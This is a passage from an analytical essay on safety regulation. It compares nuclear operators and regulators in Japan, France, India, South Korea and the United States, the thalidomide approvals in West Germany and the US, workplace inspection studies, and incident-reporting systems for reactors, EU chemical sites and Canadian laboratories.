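The Onagawa nuclear power station was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and belonged to a different company, Tohoku Electric. Its three reactors were of the same type and age as Fukushima's, according to The Conversation's *10 years after Fukushima, safety is still nuclear power's greatest challenge*, and it faced an even larger tsunami under the same weak regulator. Onagawa shut down safely with little damage.

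The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014) attributes the difference to the two companies' attitudes to safety. Tohoku Electric built its main buildings almost 15 metres above the sea, largely because one of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on it when colleagues expected much smaller waves. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, and the tsunami rose to less than a metre below the site.

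The comparison is close to a natural experiment, because the country, regulator, reactor type and earthquake were the same. It shows that a good operator can keep a plant safe under a bad regulator. It is weaker evidence about corporate culture in general, because TEPCO also owned Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, which narrowly escaped disaster partly because the tsunami was lower there. Reflected waves had combined to raise the tsunami at Daiichi, but at Daini it was only 9 metres high, and the site stood at 12 metres. Some water still came in, and the staff saved the reactors with difficulty.

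Tokai-2, a plant owned by a third company, also came close to disaster. Its owner was building a wall around the pits that held the seawater pumps and sealing the gaps where pipes entered, but one pit was still unsealed when the tsunami came. Water flooded that pit and knocked out the cooling for one emergency generator. The sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the other two generators.

The protection of Japan's coastal plants thus depended heavily on each company's judgement. An effective regulator would have noticed that some plants stood much higher or had better seals than others, and made the rest improve their protection to match. NISA could not do this for tsunamis because it did not review the companies' calculations.

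### How France built a safe fleet without an independent regulator

France is the hardest case for the view that independence is essential. In 1973, just before a huge building programme, the government set up a small regulator inside the industry ministry. By 1985, 56 of the 58 reactors in the later fleet were running or under construction, and none has had a meltdown or a major release. Devanney, in *Conflict of interest yes please*, points out that France corrected this conflict of interest only after it had almost completely decarbonised its electricity, and claims that its plants had harmed no member of the public.

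Mangeon and Pallez (2018), in *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*, use about 300 documents and a few interviews to reconstruct how the French system worked. Mangeon worked at the French nuclear safety institute. Three organisations shared the work: the regulator, a safety institute inside the atomic energy commission, and Électricité de France (EDF), the only company that ran nuclear power stations. Their engineers had trained at the same schools and known one another for years.

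EDF submitted a safety report for each plant, and a standing group of experts examined it. The group included officials, public scientists and people from the industry. The members argued until they agreed, which they called "technical dialogue" and others nicknamed "French cooking". France had almost no binding law on nuclear safety until the mid-1970s. On paper, this system looks a lot like Japan's closed circle.

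One explanation for France's success is its single, expert state operator. EDF could apply a lesson from one plant to all the others, and engineers who knew the plants could challenge its calculations. But a state operator is not enough, since Soviet state operators ran Chernobyl. France also had a group outside EDF with enough knowledge to argue with it, whereas NISA did not even review TEPCO's tsunami calculations. The French regulator lacked legal independence but had access to a technical civil service, which NISA seems to have lacked most.

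A second explanation is that France built many copies of a few designs. Lester and McCabe (1993) attributed the better reliability of French reactors then to this standardisation and to the single operator. Standard designs let engineers learn faster, but they also spread a flaw to every copy. In late 2021, EDF found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one reactor and then had to shut down and check many others. Standardisation helps only if the design is sound, and the Soviet Union had also built many copies of the Chernobyl design.

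France also relied on American nuclear rules at first. It had licensed its main reactor design from the American company Westinghouse, and for the first two plants EDF and the safety authorities agreed to apply the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The French experts used a plant in Pennsylvania as their model and cited American regulations in their opinions. France therefore benefited from rules written by an independent foreign regulator. From the mid-1970s, French engineers replaced the American rules with their own.

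Luck could also explain much of the record. Of France's 2,561 reactor-years up to 2024, roughly 1,500 came before the 2006 reform. If meltdowns happened on average once every 2,000 reactor-years, a fleet would have a 47 percent chance of running for 1,500 reactor-years without one. France's main fleet had run for less time than that before the reform, so its chance would have been higher.

France's older reactors had two partial meltdowns, both at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980. Both happened in gas-cooled reactors of a type the country later abandoned. Two meltdowns in about 1,500 reactor-years is a worse rate than the world average in Raju's count, but two events are too few to prove that French reactors were more dangerous.

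France also had a close call in December 1999, when a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant, near Bordeaux, without causing a meltdown. Acton and Hibbs report that European countries then greatly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events, and that Japanese companies knew about the flood. The French regulator was still part of the government at the time, and Japan could have learned the same lesson without changing its law.

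The French case shows that a country can build reactors quickly and run them for decades without a legally independent regulator if the officials and their advisers are competent. It does not show that closeness to the industry is harmless. Devanney also praises how quickly Japan built some 60 reactors under its industry ministry, but three of them melted down.

The French government later changed the system largely because the public had stopped trusting it. Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, dates the turning point to 1986 and 1987, when officials faced accusations of hiding how much Chernobyl fallout had reached France. In 2002, the safety institute separated from the atomic energy commission. A law of June 2006 then made the regulator an authority independent of the government. Its five commissioners served six-year terms that could not be renewed, so they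 had no reason to seek favor in the hope of reappointment.

A law of 21 May 2024 changed the system again by merging the regulator with the safety institute from the start of 2025. Deputies had rejected the merger in 2023, but this time it passed the National Assembly by 260 votes to 259. The law's title describes the merger as a response to the revival of the nuclear industry.

Lorino opposes the merger. He estimates that stopping a large reactor costs about 1.2 million euros a day, which puts pressure on whoever decides. Experts in a separate institute can assess the risk more calmly. The institute had also published most of its advice since 2016, so the public could see when the regulator departed from it. That is a good argument for publishing the advice, but a merged body could do that too. In the Japanese study, however, having experts inside the agency helped make the regulator independent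 in practice.

Lorino also argues that twenty years without a serious incident had proved that the old arrangement worked. That is about 1,100 reactor-years, and a fleet with the world's average meltdown rate would have a better than even chance of running that long without a meltdown. The accident record will not settle the argument over the merger for decades.

### Why some governments reform and others wait

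Accidents prompt many reforms, but some governments act on them and others do not. *Breaking the iron triangle around nuclear safety regulation* (Andrews-Speed and Putra, 2024) compares France, Japan and India. It finds that a serious accident can create the chance to break an "iron triangle", a closed alliance of powerful groups, typically officials, politicians and companies, that all gain from promoting an industry. How far and how fast reform then goes depends on how engaged civil society is, on pressure from international organisations and, most of all in these three countries, on how power is distributed among the political elite and what they think of nuclear energy.

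Three cases are too few to rank causes with confidence, and Andrews-Speed and Putra explain why regulators are independent, not how safe reactors are. Their finding still matters for interpreting the accident record. If leaders who take safety seriously are the ones who create independent regulators, they may also insist on better plants. A country with an independent regulator could then have fewer accidents even if independence contributed nothing.

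India is the clearest case of delay in establishing an independent regulator. The government created the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board by executive order in 1983. The board answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the department responsible for building and running the reactors. After Fukushima, the government introduced a bill to create a statutory regulator, but it lapsed in 2014 without a vote. In December 2025, parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which gave the existing board a basis in statute and opened nuclear power to private companies. The board now has a stronger legal position, but its independence in practice will depend on who chooses its members and whether they can refuse to approve the government's own plants.

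India has never had a meltdown at a power reactor, but in 1993 a turbine fire at Narora cut all power to a reactor for about 17 hours, and the operators kept the fuel cool with water from firefighting pumps. India's nuclear regulatory board was subordinate to the industry before the fire and for three decades afterwards, which suggests that a near miss alone may not be enough to prompt reform.

South Korea moved much faster. In October 2011, months after Fukushima, it moved responsibility for nuclear safety from the science ministry to a separate commission. In February 2012, the Kori 1 reactor lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance because a backup generator failed to start, and the plant's managers hid the event for more than a month. Investigators then discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts over several years. The forgeries had mostly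 begun under the old regulator, so they are not evidence against the new commission. But creating the commission did not immediately change the state-owned operator's habits, just as the American reform of 1975 had not immediately changed the regulator's.

### What the outage statistics measure

Kan's *Global patterns and drivers of unplanned nuclear reactor outages* compares 541 reactors in 33 countries from 2003 to 2023. The average reactor lost about 344 hours a year to unplanned outages, or 4 percent of the time, and a significant share of reactors lost much more. Most outages came from equipment failures. Reactors that spent longer in planned maintenance had fewer unplanned stops, and state-owned reactors did better than private ones. Countries with long experience and continuous construction also did better. None of these factors describes the regulator, so the results cannot show whether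 independence made a difference.

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) studies whether electricity market reforms made reactors more reliable. Its main analysis follows 552 reactors month by month from 1970 to 2017. It compares each reactor's reliability before and after its country privatised plants, separated power generation from the grid, or opened a competitive wholesale market, and adjusts for worldwide trends. The theory is that owners who keep the extra income from a running plant will try harder to avoid stoppages.

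In the United States and Canada, reliability rose substantially. Privately owned reactors separated from the grid business could deliver about 7 percentage points more of their maximum output than those that were not separated. Government-owned reactors gained about 11 points where both separation and competition were introduced. Elsewhere, the effects were small or absent, and some partial reforms were associated with a fall in reliability. Benson calls the results preliminary. An alternative method, designed to account for governments choosing when to reform, gave smaller effects, possibly zero, but he did not yet trust his coding of it.

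These reforms changed markets rather than safety regulators, but several countries changed both within a few decades. A researcher who credited a new regulator with making reactors more reliable might therefore be seeing the effect of new owners or a new market.

Neither study measures the risk of a serious accident directly. A good result, like a low count of emergency shutdowns, can also mean that nobody has looked for the flaw that should stop the reactor. South Korea's unplanned losses from 2009 to 2018 were 1.5 percent of potential output, the second lowest of the ten countries in Benson's table, even though that period included the hidden blackout at Kori and the forged certificates.

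French reactors look much worse on the same measure. According to the IAEA's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor*, they lost 15.2 percent of their potential output to unplanned causes between 2022 and 2024, against 0.4 percent in China. In 2022 alone, they lost 22.5 percent, against a world average of 5.6 percent in the IAEA's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor Trend*. Much of the difference came from EDF's search for cracked pipes, which worsened France's score but made its reactors safer.

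The record of Chernobyl-type reactors also suggests that reliability can be a poor measure of safety. Benson finds that their availability fell by about 9 percentage points after 1986, relative to other reactors. After the accident, Soviet engineers added more neutron-absorbing material to the cores and changed the control rods. The reactors were almost certainly safer afterwards, but they were less reliable by Benson's measure.

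## Did expert staff and frequent inspection prevent accidents?

Inspections probably reduce ordinary workplace injuries, by about 9 percent in the best study. American reactors that spent longer under licence review also reported fewer minor incidents later, although the reviews may not have been the cause. It is much harder to show that expert officials prevent meltdowns and other disasters, because such events are rare. The argument that they do is based on how expert regulators work and on a few episodes in which different countries faced the same danger.

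### What an expert official can do

Suppose an electricity company tells the regulator that if its nuclear plant loses all power, the batteries will run the control-room instruments for eight hours. A generalist official can check that this figure is above the legal minimum. An engineer can also ask how old the batteries are, how cold the battery room gets and which instruments the company left out of its estimate, and may find that the batteries would last only five hours.

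Regulators can find a mistake in a calculation more easily than they can notice that the operator never did the calculation, because the documents a company submits describe only the dangers it has thought about. Japan's former regulator, for example, never commissioned a model of how far a tsunami would run up the slope at Fukushima. An official who has seen how other plants protect themselves against floods is more likely to ask for such a model.

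Expertise also helps officials persuade ministers. Refusing approval costs the operator money at once, while nobody sees the accident it prevented. The company's engineers may tell the minister that the danger is imaginary. A minister who can't judge the physics is more likely to trust an official who can answer the engineers point by point. The same knowledge lets officials approve a sound design quickly, without asking for more paperwork to protect themselves.

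Many civil services, including Japan's, prefer generalists and move them to a new post every two or three years. Rotation gives officials less time to form corrupt friendships and teaches them how the whole government works. But a newcomer may need a year or more to understand a reactor that the company's engineers may have worked on for decades, so the official ends up relying on the company's explanations. Officials who will soon leave also have little reason to start a dispute that could last for years.

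American nuclear inspectors move often too. In November 1997, the ordinary inspectors stationed at plants had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in April 1994 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC], 1997). But they had worked for the NRC for about five years, and their senior colleagues for nearly ten. An inspector who moves from one reactor to another can still use most of what they learned at the first, unlike a generalist who moves from reactors to road-building.

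The NRC's "resident inspectors" work at nuclear plants every day. The NRC's predecessor first tried this in 1974, and there were 20 resident inspectors in 1978. After the Three Mile Island accident the programme grew much faster, and by 1981 it covered every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC now keeps at least two inspectors at each plant, where they visit the control room, read the logbooks and watch the operators work.

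France decided against resident inspectors. ASN, the French regulator until 2025, wanted its inspectors to share experience in a larger office and to see many different sites. It also thought this kept the responsibilities of inspector and operator clearer. A resident inspector knows one plant better, but one who visits many is more likely to notice that a plant differs from the others. Serious accidents are too rare to show which arrangement is safer.

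### Thalidomide in West Germany and the United States

Medicines usually allow a closer comparison between countries than reactors do, because the same product can reach several countries at once. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. West Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Taken in early pregnancy, it can stop a baby's arms and legs from forming and can damage the heart, eyes and ears.

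Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn (2021), in *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, write that West Germany lacked effective drug laws or oversight and left the regulation of medicines to the medical profession's own associations. A company could sell a new medicine without first showing the state that it was safe. They put the number of children harmed by thalidomide at about 5,000 in West Germany, many of whom died young, and 10,000 or more worldwide.

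In the United States, a 1938 law required companies to send evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, sales could begin. Richardson-Merrell, which held the American licence for thalidomide, applied in September 1960. The FDA gave the file to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

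Kelsey thought the evidence was too thin and declared the application incomplete, so the 60 days started again. A few months later, she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had suffered nerve damage after taking the drug for a long time. She asked the company about this and requested evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She had learned in the 1940s, while working on malaria drugs, that some medicines cross the placenta. The company complained repeatedly to her superiors, who supported her. The application was still pending in November 1961, when Grünenthal withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to birth defects.

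WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts only 17 thalidomide cases in the United States. Relative to population, West Germany had nearly 1,000 times as many. The American count is probably too low, since a Religion & Liberty Online review of a book by the novelist Jennifer Vanderbes reports that the drug harmed dozens of American children. But even if the true number was 100, West Germany's rate was more than 150 times the American rate.

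Kelsey could block sales of thalidomide in the United States, but she could not stop Richardson-Merrell from giving doctors tablets to try on their patients, because the law of the time barely controlled such trials. Thousands of Americans took the drug although the FDA had not approved it, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the FDA was still reviewing the drug and would probably have approved it in the end. *Thalidomide-Revisited* gives nerve damage in adults, rather than birth defects, as the reason the drug did not win approval. So Kelsey did not foresee the disaster, and luck played a part. But by refusing to accept weak evidence, she delayed the drug long enough for doctors in other countries to discover the harm. The delay would have protected Americans much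 less if other countries had not sold the drug first.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of Kelsey's expertise from that of her legal power. A pharmacologist as good as Kelsey would have had no application to refuse in West Germany, while an FDA official without her training might have let the 60 days run out. National wealth is a less likely explanation, since East Germany's expert committee on medicines rejected thalidomide even though the country was poorer than West Germany.

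Congress responded in 1962 by letting the FDA require proof that a medicine works before a company could sell it. *Thalidomide*, a chapter published by Oxford University Press, attributes this reform partly to a decision to highlight Kelsey's role. The story was politically useful, which may be one reason early accounts left out the American victims.

### Did longer licence reviews make reactors safer?

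American nuclear licensing provides a statistical test of whether careful review makes a technology safer. A utility used to need a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to run it. At each stage it submitted a report describing the design and analysing its safety. If the regulator's staff found a gap, they asked for an amendment, which could mean changing the plant. Companies could ignore these requests but rarely did, because the commissioners might then refuse the licence.

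Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, measured how long these reviews took. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator had to prepare its own environmental impact statements instead of relying on the utilities' reports. Construction-permit reviews that ended before the ruling took 14 months on average, those under way at the time took 40, and later ones took 33. Operating-licence reviews lengthened even more, from an average of 21 months before the ruling to 82 months for later applications. Reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause.

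Benson then counted the reports that operators must send to the regulator about events such as unplanned shutdowns, failed safety equipment and releases above the limit. His data covered 115 reactors from 1984, when the same reporting rules began to apply to all of them, to 2020. An operating-licence review that was 1 percent longer was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reports a month. At that rate, a reactor with an 82-month review would be expected to file about 42 percent fewer reports than one with a 21-month review (82/21 ≈ 3.9, and 3.9^(−0.4) ≈ 0.58).

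Benson writes that his data and methods do not establish causation. One alternative explanation is that later reactors had better designs as well as longer reviews. To deal with this, he compared reactors in the same calendar year, adjusted for their age and size, and then tried narrower comparisons.

| Which reactors the analysis compares | Change in monthly reports for a 1% longer review |
|---|---|
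| All, adjusted for age (main analysis) | −0.41% |
| Those that entered service in the same year | −0.51% |
| Those that applied for an operating licence in the same year | −0.27% |
| Those with the same reactor model and type of containment | −0.30% |
| Those in the same group of closely similar reactors | −0.39% |

None of these estimates is statistically different from −0.4 percent. Even the smallest estimate would mean about 31 percent fewer reports after a review four times as long, so changes in design are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

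Benson's study does much less to answer the objection that long reviews may reflect careful operators. A utility that answers every question thoroughly and refuses to hurry could have both a longer review and a better-run plant. Benson adjusted for the experience of the firms that designed and built each plant, and in one check for its cost and construction time, which left the estimate at −0.40. But he had no data on the quality of construction, and none of these adjustments measures how careful the plant's owner was. Careless builders also attract more questions, which could bias the estimate in the other direction and make long reviews look less useful than they are.

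Review time is also an imperfect measure of expert attention. The regulator reviewed the application for an operating licence while the company finished the plant, so a review could take longer because the company ran short of money. Licensing the two reactors at Watts Bar, in Tennessee, took much longer than usual because construction had stopped.

Other results in the study only weakly support the idea that scrutiny was what mattered. Reactors whose safety reports needed more amendments did not have fewer incidents later. Benson suggests that the amendments brought weak plants up to the standard of the others, which would leave no difference to find. That may be true, but he would need other data to test it.

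Benson found that the length of the construction-permit review made no difference to later incidents either. One possible reason is that companies often began building before they had finished the design, so reviewers had less to examine at that stage. Linda Cohen's 1979 study, which Benson summarises, found that objections about accident safety added about 11 months to a construction-permit review. She concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulator's own doubts about safety, rather than from opponents trying to obstruct the process. This suggests that the delays reflected real scrutiny, even though longer reviews at this stage did not lead to fewer incidents.

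Benson's method could also miss the most valuable work expert officials do. In 1972, the regulator began 18 months of hearings on emergency cooling systems, then applied the resulting rules even to reactors that already had licences. A study like his, which looks for differences between reactors, would not detect the effect of a rule that improves them all at once.

Finally, the incidents in these reports were rarely serious, and operators learned a lot after getting their licences. The typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, a much larger change than Benson links to about five extra years of licence review.

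### Why it matters who inspects

Every American plant has resident inspectors, so comparing plants can show whether it matters who the inspectors are. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2024) found that plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and employees who were less well trained for emergencies. The NRC tended to assign less experienced inspectors to the distant plants, and training there declined as a result. In a revised version of the paper (2025), they estimate that doubling an inspector's experience raises emergency-training scores by 0.3 percentage points, a small gain. They value this at about $1.2 billion a year across the industry, but that figure measures avoided losses of revenue.

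Distance probably has little to do with how well a company runs its plant, but it may affect safety in other ways, for example by making it harder to recruit good staff. The study therefore gives moderate support to the idea that inspectors' experience matters and that their daily presence alone is not enough.

Experience may matter partly because inspectors miss violations, which also distorts any count of them. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) tried to correct for this with a statistical model of more than 1,000 NRC inspections. The model allows for violations that inspectors failed to detect and for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. He used it to study how detection rates varied among inspectors and how undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants.

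Inspectors also differ in what they choose to record. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Nuclear Power* (2013) that the NRC region with the fewest reactors and the fewest inspection hours had the most low-level findings. The NRC investigated and confirmed that its regional offices applied some guidance differently. Regions differed less in their more serious findings, so the inconsistency seems to be mainly in minor matters that require judgement.

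In 1993, an anti-nuclear group compared the NRC's public reports with secret ones by the industry's own inspectors. The NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings the industry's inspectors had found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC's inspectors had access to the industry's findings, so they may have known about some of these problems and thought them too minor to publish.

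The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that NRC inspectors look at perhaps 1 in 20 of the tasks at a plant, and infers that for every problem they find, 19 others go undetected. That would be right if inspectors chose tasks at random, but an inspector who knows where trouble usually starts will check those places first and miss fewer of the serious problems. This is another reason to value inspectors' experience over hours of inspection. The NRC has proposed cutting its inspections, although officials told KEYT, a Californian television station, that this would not affect resident inspectors. The cuts would therefore fall mainly on visits by other inspectors, including specialists.

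### Random inspections in California

The most trustworthy evidence about inspections comes from ordinary workplaces. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost fell by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

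Random selection removes the bias that arises when inspectors go where they expect trouble. The study also used insurance claims to count injuries, instead of the logs that companies keep for the safety agency. Those logs can be misleading. Levine told a congressional subcommittee in 2012 that reported injuries at very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal agency imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few of them for bad record-keeping.

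The study was not a full randomised trial. Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to inspect. A review by the Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as "moderate". But inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the matching is unlikely to explain the whole result. Most earlier studies also found that at least some inspections reduced injuries, although three careful ones, from 1979 and 1991, found no effect.

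Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections harmed businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also detected no difference in employment, sales or credit ratings.

These results are hard to apply to reactors or large chemical works. The firms had 34 employees on average, and the injuries were mostly everyday ones, which can become less frequent even while the risk of an explosion grows. Spotting a missing guard on a saw also takes much less specialist knowledge than judging whether a cooling system will work in an emergency. The study compares an inspection with no inspection, so it can't show how much more a better-trained inspector would have achieved. It also leaves out any benefit at firms that became safer because they expected an inspection, so the inspection programme's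 total effect may have been larger than 9 percent.

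## Does reporting incidents make an industry safer?

Incident reports make an industry safer only if somebody uses them to change how plants run. Bizet, Bonev and Leveque (2020), in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, found that local monitoring of French nuclear power stations led managers to follow the reporting rules more faithfully but had little or no direct effect on safety.

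For an incident to help prevent a later accident, someone has to notice it, report it, work out its cause and share the finding with other plants that run the same risk, and those plants have to change something. If each of these five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 59 percent of incidents lead to a change (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). If each succeeds 80 percent of the time, about a third do.

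### Warnings before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and after about twenty minutes an operator realised what had happened and closed a second valve on the same line. The fuel was undamaged. Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with their emergency pumps eighteen months later.

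Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. In February 1978 one of its engineers, Bert Dunn, warned that the Davis-Besse sequence could have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power. He wanted the company to tell its customers not to cut back the emergency cooling pumps too early. Colleagues in another department raised a technical question about his advice, nobody settled it, and the instruction went out only after the Three Mile Island accident. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had also been raising concerns about Davis-Besse for months, and he got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident. President Carter's commission later found that the type of valve that stuck open at both plants had done so nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

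On 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear plant were restarting a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's when power surged in one part of the core. A fuel channel burst and released radioactive material. The accident exposed some of the weaknesses that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor in 1986. Soviet specialists investigated and recommended changes, but different ministries ran the two plants and the government kept the accident secret. The international advisory group that reassessed Chernobyl in 1992 concluded that Chernobyl's staff had not known what happened at Leningrad or why, and that the earlier accident had led to very limited changes in design and operation.

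In both countries, engineers noticed the event and largely understood it, but the finding never reached the operators who most needed it. But the right warning is easy to pick out afterwards. American operators were sending the regulator thousands of event reports a year in the late 1970s, and nobody knows how many equally alarming memos described dangers that never led to an accident.

### How nuclear operators report events

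American operators telephone the NRC about the most urgent events within hours. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, they must then send a written report within 60 days of discovering an event. These reports, which Benson counted in his study of licence reviews, must cover any condition that could have stopped a safety system from working. Each must give the cause of each failure, the manufacturer and model of each failed part, and the operator's plan to prevent a repeat. It must also mention similar earlier events, but only those at the same plant. The rule would not have required Three Mile Island's owner to look for what had happened in Ohio, so it is up to the NRC and the operators' own institute to spot patterns across plants.

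The NRC received 165 of these reports in 2024 (Hunter 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Its staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as possible precursors, meaning events with at least a one in a million chance of ending in core damage. The NRC also sends Congress a yearly list of "abnormal occurrences", the events it considers most significant for public health or safety. No event at a commercial nuclear power plant qualified in fiscal year 2025 (Federal Register 2026).

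A compulsory reporting system can still miss an event for a long time. The NRC did not recognise until January 2026 that a fiscal year 2024 event at a medical imaging company in Massachusetts might belong on the list. The agency had received no immediate notification, and the contractor that ran its database had not noticed that the event met the criteria.

In France, operators must declare a significant event to the regulator within 48 hours of detecting it, according to *Traitement des écarts, des événements et échelle INES* (2022). They then have two months to send an analysis and a list of corrective measures. EDF declared 784 safety events, 118 radiation-protection events and 70 environmental events in 2025, according to *Les centrales nucléaires d'EDF* (2026) by ASNR, the regulator formed in the 2025 merger.

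EDF declared about 14 safety events for each of its 57 reactors, against fewer than two reports for each of the 94 American reactors in 2024. The gap is probably there because French operators have to declare much smaller deviations, since French reactors are very unlikely to be eight times as dangerous. The two totals are therefore almost no help in judging which country's plants are safer.

The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990, makes individual events easier to compare. It runs from level 0, for a deviation with no safety significance, to level 7, for a major accident such as Chernobyl or Fukushima. Three Mile Island was rated level 5. Governments use the scale voluntarily and rate their own events, and the IAEA asks them to report anything at level 2 or above within 24 hours. EDF had two level 2 events in 2025, both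 involving radioactive contamination on a worker's body.

### Chemical accidents in the European Union

The EU's database of chemical accidents, eMARS, collects reports from governments rather than companies. The operator of a high-hazard site tells its national authority about a major accident. The government must then report it to the European Commission as soon as practicable and within a year, according to the European Environment Agency, which took over the database from the Joint Research Centre in January 2026.

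An accident counts as major if, for example, it kills someone or causes at least two million euros of damage at the site. A government may also submit a near miss if it thinks others can learn from it. The European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports 87 entries for 2019 to 2022 across about 11,000 sites. These were 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one other event.

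Near misses should be far more common than accidents, so a database with fewer near misses than accidents must be leaving most of them out. This weakens eMARS as an early warning system, because operators can learn from near misses before anyone gets hurt. Some countries collect more reports nationally. France has required the operators of its classified industrial sites to report both accidents and incidents online since January 2026, according to *Accidents et incidents technologiques survenus en 2025* (2026) by BARPI, the government office that analyses industrial accidents.

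The Commission's report presents the accident data as evidence that the law works. It gives an average of 22 major accidents a year for 2019 to 2022, but that appears to be the average for all 87 entries for those years. The 62 major accidents average about 16 a year, compared with the 33 a year that Wood gives for 2014 to 2018. Much of the apparent fall may come from late reports. The Commission notes that reports typically arrive six months to two years after an accident, and the database had 24 major accidents for 2021 but only six for 2022. Britain's departure from the EU also removed about 8 percent of the sites.

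### Laboratory exposures in Canada

Canada runs one of the few national systems devoted to laboratory exposures. Laboratories need a federal licence to work with all but the least dangerous human pathogens and toxins. If someone may have been exposed, the licence holder must tell the Public Health Agency of Canada "without delay" and later send a follow-up report on the causes and corrective measures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analyses these reports.

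The agency received 185 reports in 2024 from holders of 1,052 licences. Of these, 102 concerned possible exposures, and investigators confirmed 71, which affected 132 people. One infection was confirmed and two were suspected. The median report of a confirmed exposure arrived five days after the event, compared with 16 days in 2016. The slowest report in 2024 took 57 days, while one in 2018 took more than five years.

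Government public health laboratories had 262 confirmed exposures per 1,000 licences, while private companies had 11.5. Some of the gap must reflect differences in the work, because a licence may cover a large diagnostic laboratory or a small firm that rarely opens a culture dish. But companies may also report less. Their six confirmed incidents affected an average of four people each, more than in any other sector, as one would expect if companies mostly reported larger incidents. Tran and colleagues suggest instead that more people may have been working nearby. They can't estimate how many incidents go unreported, and they have no comparable foreign system to check their figures against.

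### Why a rising count can be good news

The rate of confirmed laboratory exposures in Canada rose from 38 per 1,000 licences in 2022 to 67.5 in 2024. Over the same years, the agency ran courses, webinars and inspections to teach laboratories how to report, and reporting delays shortened. Tran and colleagues think better reporting and the return to normal work after the pandemic may explain part of the rise. The 2024 rate was not statistically different from the 2016 to 2023 average.

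One way to separate better reporting from worse safety is to look at events that nobody can hide. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Are older nuclear reactors less safe?*, did this with more than 19,000 events that EDF declared to the French regulator between 1973 and 2015. When a reactor shuts down automatically, it stops producing electricity, so the regulator is certain to hear about it. The total number of declared events rose over the decades, which on its own would suggest that safety was getting worse, but automatic shutdowns fell steadily.

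The total rose partly because EDF added reactors until 1999 and because the regulator tightened its reporting criteria. Bizet and colleagues therefore limited their main analysis to the years from 1997 to 2015, when the criteria for the events they studied did not change. At the smaller French reactors, each extra year of age raised the expected number of automatic shutdowns by 15 percent in 1997 but only 6 percent in 2014, which suggests that EDF had become better at managing ageing equipment. When they analysed all declared events instead, the differences between reactors looked smaller because uneven reporting had hidden some of the differences in safety.

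A later version of the study, *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?* by Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, uses more than 13,000 small incidents and describes a different pattern, in which safety first improves with age and later declines. The estimated effect of age therefore seems to depend on the method. The problem with raw totals remains in both versions.

EDF's *Analyse de sûreté de la campagne d'arrêts 2025* says that the number of declarations shows how well the site detects anomalies. That may be true, but operators have an interest in this interpretation, and the operator of a badly run plant could say the same. The claim is more convincing when serious events fall and minor reports hold steady. French nuclear operators declared 115 events at levels 1 and 2 in 2019 and 88 in 2023, while level 0 declarations stayed broadly stable, according to testimony to the Assemblée nationale, the lower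 house of parliament. If operators had been hiding events, they would probably have hidden minor ones too.

### Punishment and protection

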